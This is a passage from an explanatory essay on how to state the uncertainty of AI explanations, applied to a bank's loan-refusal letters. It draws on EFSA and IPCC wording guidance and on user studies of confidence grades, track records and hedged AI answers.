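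The inference can only be cautious because most of these studies asked whether people believed an answer, not whether they believed the reasons for it. Palod and colleagues did ask whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written, but for only 57% of the chains of thought, which the answering model had produced while working out its answer. Even if a chain of thought is an incomplete record, this suggests that readers can't recognise a faithful explanation by how helpful it seems.

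A direct test could show people the bank's file with a letter based on (a), (b) or (c), make the stated reason false in half the cases, and ask how likely the reason is to be right. For (a), the false cases would have to come from errors in the file. The main question would be whether the kind of explanation changes how well people tell true reasons from false ones. Tešić and Hahn faced a similar problem when they tested whether an explanation's effect depends on who gives it. They estimated they needed about 240 people per group, four times as many as for a simple comparison. With three kinds of explanation, each true or false, that would mean six groups and about 1,440 people, slightly fewer than Bansal and colleagues recruited.

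## How to state the uncertainty of an explanation

Once a bank knows how uncertain its explanation is, it still has to tell the applicant in a way she will understand. Some of the most detailed advice on this comes from EFSA, the European food agency, which asks its scientists for numbers wherever they can give them. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight forms that a statement of uncertainty can take. The examples below apply them to the loan.

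| Form | Example | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified conclusion | "Debt raised your score." | None, or uncertainty that the writer left out |
| Description of a source | "Our income records may be out of date." | Unmeasured |
| Words or symbols for its size | "The uncertainty is low." | Unmeasured, unless the words have numerical definitions |
| Inconclusive assessment | "We cannot tell whether debt mattered." | Unmeasured |
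| Precise probability | "We are 90% certain that debt raised your score." | Measured |
| Approximate probability | "We are 66–90% certain that debt raised your score." | Measured |
| Probability distribution | A curve showing how probable each possible contribution of debt is | Measured |
| Two-dimensional distribution | A curve showing how debt's contribution varies between applicants, with a band around it | Measured, with variation and lack of knowledge kept apart |

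Unqualified conclusions are the hardest of these to interpret, because someone who reads only the headline can't distinguish them from explanations that are certain. EFSA issues them for some routine assessments, which follow a standard procedure with safety margins that already allow for the usual uncertainties. It also issues them when the law or the officials in charge require a plain "safe" or "not safe", in which case the scientists put their doubts in the body of the report or an annex.

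### Wording for different readers

EFSA writes for three levels of reader, which it calls entry, informed and technical. An entry-level news story might give only the conclusion and a percentage. An informed reader also gets the main reasons for the doubt, and a technical reader gets the full analysis. One text can serve all three if the simplest statement comes first.

Much of the advice from Hart and colleagues concerns small choices of wording:

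| Instead of | Write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "likely (66–90% certain)" | "66–90% certain (likely)" | People read the pair more consistently in English when the number comes first |
| "5% certain that the virus will arrive" | "95% certain that it will not arrive" | "5% certain" sounds like weak support for something that probably won't happen |
| "between 5 and 20 mg" | "between 5 and 20 mg, with 95% certainty" | A range without a probability has no definite meaning |
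| "about 80% certain" | "66–90% certain" | People disagree about how much "about" covers |
| "90% certain that at most 0.03% of sheep" | "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep" | Two percentages in one sentence are easy to confuse |

They prefer "certainty" to "confidence" because "confidence interval" has a technical meaning. They also want writers to make clear that "90% certain" is the experts' joint judgement, because readers could take it to mean that 90% of the experts agree.

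Experiments support some of these rules, but others come from the working group's judgement. Hart and colleagues reviewed 57 papers and found that most measured how people felt about a risk after reading a message, not whether they had understood it. Few dealt with the kind of probability EFSA uses, which expresses an expert's judgement about a single question.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

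*Evidence based Uncertainty analysis* (Lofstedt and Bouder, 2017) criticised EFSA's draft guidance on analysing uncertainty before this advice existed, but its objections apply equally to publishing the results. It cites American studies by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which many people wanted a simple answer on whether a substance was safe. Some questioned the competence or honesty of an agency that discussed its uncertainty. When scientists disagreed about an environmental health risk, 65% assumed "the worst case is true, just in case".

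Lofstedt and Bouder also worry about misuse, and expect both opponents and supporters of regulation to quote EFSA's uncertainty statements out of context. Opponents of climate regulation have cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, and campaigners against some chemicals have cited it as a reason for a ban. (Merck, a drug company, helped fund their research.) EFSA replied that the risk of closer scrutiny was a reason to improve the assessments and the communication, not to limit transparency.

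Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, to test how stating uncertainty affects trust. A total of 5,780 people read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements, such as saying that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower, caused most of the fall, while numerical ranges had little effect.

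This is good evidence against the fear that giving a range will destroy trust, at least for ordinary statistics. It doesn't address misuse by interest groups, and a refused applicant has more at stake than someone reading the news. Lofstedt and Bouder have a stronger case when they ask agencies to test their messages on readers before sending them out. EFSA ran focus groups in 2016 and an online survey in 2017, although Hart and colleagues acknowledge that both had weaknesses.

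### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its likelihood terms fixed numerical meanings. EFSA adapted the scale, but its categories don't overlap and the IPCC's do:

| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
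| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |

An event with a probability of 97% is therefore "likely" under the IPCC's definition but not under EFSA's, where it is "extremely likely". Few readers look up either table. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers put the numerical range next to each term, the answers came closer to the official meanings, and people distinguished better between the terms.

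Such misreadings can change a decision. A manager who orders a new board only when a fault is at least 60% likely won't order one if he reads a technician's "very likely" as 55%, even though she meant at least 90%. Writing "at least 90% certain (very likely)" avoids this.

Numbers can mislead too. Suppose a bank adviser tells a customer that paying off a credit card will cut her risk of default by 50%. If the risk falls from 8% to 4%, the claim is true, but she may imagine a much larger benefit. Hart and colleagues recommend giving only the absolute figures, because the relative figure influences people even when they see both.

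### Percentages and track records

Many specialists in risk communication recommend frequencies, such as "1 in 10", over percentages. Hart and colleagues are more cautious because, in many of the supporting studies, people had to combine several probabilities, for example to work out the chance of disease after a positive test. Frequencies make that calculation easier, but a reader who only has to understand one stated probability may not need them. In one study of weather forecasts, people understood percentages better than frequencies.

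Stating a frequency also requires a group of cases to count. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, used an AI system's past predictions. Their 86 participants imagined a retirement village where the system predicted residents' risk of heart disease and gave reasons. One group read that the system was 90% confident. Another group also read that it had correctly predicted the outcome for 180 of 200 similar residents. In half of the cases, the figure was 65% instead of 90%.

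Whether a prediction came with a percentage or a track record made no significant difference to how willing people were to accept it, but the size of the percentage did. On a seven-point scale, willingness rose by 0.5 after people read 90% and fell by about 0.25 after they read 65%.

A third group saw both versions. Asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the track record in 90 of 116 cases and the bare percentage in 10. But the track record always came second and included the percentage, so they may have preferred it only because it gave them more information. The study measured acceptance and opinion, not whether people accepted the right predictions.

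Readers can see from a track record how much evidence is behind the percentage. In the group that saw only track records, willingness rose when the record covered 200 residents and fell when it covered 20. This is sensible, because a system that was right in 180 of 200 cases probably has a long-run accuracy between 85% and 93%, while for one that was right in 18 of 20, the range is 70% to 97%. In the group that had already seen the bare percentage, the size of the record had no clear effect on willingness.

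A bank that copies this wording has to make clear what it counted, because "right in 180 of 200 cases" describes the system's predictions, not its explanations. To give a track record for its explanation software, the bank could test the software on 200 models whose most important input is known and report how often it identifies that input.

### Showing or suppressing uncertainty in attribution scores

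In their wine-judging experiment, Wang and colleagues showed people ordinary attribution scores, scores with a ± value, or scores reduced where the measurements were uncertain. They used the ± value instead of a plot of the full distribution, which many people in a pilot couldn't read.

In the main study, 131 participants each used two versions, with 15 wines per version. The ± figures raised the time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds without improving decisions. The suppressed scores raised the average number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 and increased trust in the system by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

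This doesn't establish that suppression is better, because Wang and colleagues chose only wines for which the system recommended the correct decision. Anything that made people follow the system more closely would also have made them more accurate. With a system that is often wrong, extra trust could do harm.

Interviews with 12 other people showed how readers can misuse a ± figure. One person saw an uncertainty for the overall prediction and another for each input, and concluded that the system was less certain than before, although the input figures only divided up the overall one. Another thought a low vinegar reading ought to raise a wine's estimated quality. The system put the reading's effect at −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0, so she raised her estimate by a full point. Two people used the low end of the range to be safe, while another accepted borderline wines because their quality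 might be higher than the estimate.

Hart and colleagues recommend giving a central estimate with the range to discourage people from focusing on one end. Some of these participants still did so, even though they had a central estimate. The bank could also say that values near 0.30 are more probable than values near 0.16 or 0.44.

### Grading what nobody has measured

The IPCC uses a separate scale for confidence, which describes how well supported a finding is. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. A finding can therefore be "likely", which describes the probability of the outcome, with only "medium confidence".

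The bank could use the same approach for debt. It might report a contribution of 0.30, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.44, and add that it has low confidence in the interval because nobody has checked the model against independent data. The applicant may not know how to combine the interval with that warning.

In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) tested how people use a forecast when they are also told how confident the forecasters are in it. In each of two experiments, 90 people decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru on cold nights. Blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000, so sending them made sense if the probability of freezing was above one in six. Each forecast showed the possible temperatures as equally likely dots, so people could work out the probability by counting the dots at or below freezing.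 In a second round, each forecast also came with a note that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in it.

In the first experiment, people became more cautious as the forecasters' confidence fell. Without a grade, they took more risk than the picture justified, and with a low grade they took less. The extra caution may have been justified, because if low confidence means that the real temperature could vary more than the picture shows, people should send blankets on milder nights too. Widening the forecast's standard deviation from 2 to 3 degrees Fahrenheit raises the ideal cut-off for the average forecast from 33.9 to 34.9 degrees. But people can't tell from the word "low" whether to allow for one extra degree or five.

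People's responses also varied widely. When the forecast was graded low confidence instead of having no grade, about half of them shifted their cut-off by a degree or less, while 17 shifted it by more than two. Even a "high confidence" grade made people more cautious than no grade. This could be because the graded forecasts always came after a round of practice, or because any mention of confidence reminded people that forecasts can be wrong.

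The second experiment also varied how spread out the dots were. People responded sensibly to the spread, but the grade had less effect than in the first experiment. Depending on the spread, 32% to 41% of participants went the opposite way and took more risk with a low grade than with none. Yet the grade affected participants' stated trust in the forecasts, while the spread hardly changed it.

Padilla and colleagues recommend adding a grade to a measured forecast whenever possible. On average, their participants used the grade, but the variation between people suggests that a grade works better with some indication of how much weight to give it. If the bank can bound the effect of an unchecked assumption, that bound will help the applicant more than the word "low".

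### "I'm not sure, but"

Language models can express doubt in ordinary words. To test the effect, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For some of these people, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

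| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but by too little to rule out chance. People who never saw the AI's answers did best, which is unsurprising because half of those answers were wrong.

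Kim and colleagues had attached the phrases at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. Someone who did the opposite whenever the AI sounded unsure would have been right half the time. The improvement must have come mainly from people checking for themselves. The group that saw "I'm not sure, but" reported searching the internet themselves for about 34% of the doubtful answers, compared with 23% of the others.

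That group was about as accurate on answers without the phrase (73.6%) as on answers with it (75.7%). Both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who never saw any expression of doubt, so seeing the phrase on a few answers may have made readers more careful about all of them. The group that saw the phrase also became less willing to use the system in future.

This wording probably helps only people who can check the explanation against another source. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants, few of whom seemed to know the subjects, gave no better answers when a model's wording matched its confidence. Similarly, if a bank tells a loan applicant "we're not sure, but it was probably your debt", she can't inspect the model to find out, so the phrase makes her doubt the reason without helping her find a better one.

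### Giving the reason for the doubt

Readers who don't know why a source is unsure will guess. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen the system express doubt why it had done so. More than half thought it couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Others suspected its makers wanted to avoid liability or make it seem more human. The wording influenced these guesses. About 21% of those who read "I'm not sure" blamed the limits of the AI, compared with 7% of those who read the impersonal version.

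Stating the reason prevents such misunderstandings, but it did not clearly change how much people relied on the system in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment or Holstein and colleagues' house-price experiment.

A reason for doubt is most useful if the reader can act on it. An applicant who learns that the bank is unsure about her income can send in her payslips.

Hart and colleagues therefore recommend telling readers what could reduce the uncertainty, especially if it is large. They also advise writers to make clear that the conclusion already takes the listed doubts into account. Otherwise readers may subtract them a second time, as one of the wine judges did. For the bank's interval, this means stating which errors it covers and which it leaves out.

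### The three loan explanations, rewritten

The bank's original sentences were:

- (a) "The rule refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, and yours is 45%."
- (b) "Debt added 0.30 to your risk score, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.44."
- (c) "The model relied mainly on your debt."

Each can be rewritten so that the applicant learns what the bank guarantees, what it measured and how, what it didn't measure, and what she can do. The invented details below continue the earlier examples.

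For (a), suppose the bank has audited 200 files and found a wrong debt ratio in six of them:

> "We refused your application because your debt is more than 40% of your income. Our file shows debts of 18,000 and an income of 40,000, a ratio of 45%. If these figures are right, our rule requires a refusal. When we audited 200 files last year, we found a wrong ratio in six. We have not checked the ratio in your file. Please compare our figures with your own records, including any freelance income. If your income was at least 45,000, or your debts were 16,000 or less, we would not refuse you under this rule, and we will reconsider."

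The deduction is still certain, but the letter now shows her which part could be wrong. The rate of six errors in 200 files is measured, but it applies to files in general. If most of the errors were in freelancers' files, the bank should give freelancers their own figure.

For (b), suppose the bank uses the simple linear model from the earlier calculation, and her score was 0.10 above its limit:

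> "Your debt added 0.30 to your risk score, compared with an average applicant whose debt is 30% of income. That is exactly what our model calculated from your file. If you reduce your debt from 45% to 40% of your income and nothing else changes, this model will give you a score within our limit. Our records and the model's weight for debt may both contain errors. Allowing for these, we estimate that debt's true contribution is between 0.16 and 0.44, with values near the middle the most probable. Such ranges should contain the true figure in about 95 cases out of 100, if we have judged the size of the errors correctly. We have not measured whether risk rises in a straight line with debt. You can ask us to check your debt and income records."

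The bank gives the exact figure first because the applicant can act on it. It puts the interval for debt's true effect on risk in a separate paragraph, for readers who want it. The bank doesn't say "95% certain" because EFSA uses that phrase for an expert judgement that covers as many doubts as possible, and the calculation behind the bank's interval leaves some out.

For (c), the bank has no measurement to report:

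> "Our model used your debt, income and payment history. A separate program estimated that your debt mattered most. We ran that program only once and have not tested how often it is right, so we don't recommend paying off debt because of this letter alone. If you tell us how much you could repay, we will run the model again with the lower debt and send you the result."

This version no longer looks like (a), and the applicant doesn't have to interpret "probably" or "mainly". All three letters are longer than the sentences they replace, and readers tend to trust longer explanations more, so the bank should test the letters first. It could give each letter to a sample of people and ask them which statements might be wrong and what they would do next. If many readers of (c) say they would start by paying off their debt, the warning isn't working.

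The offer in (c) may be more useful to the applicant than a better ranking of the inputs. If the model still rejects her application with her debt at 35% of income, she will know that reducing her debt to that level would not have got her the loan.
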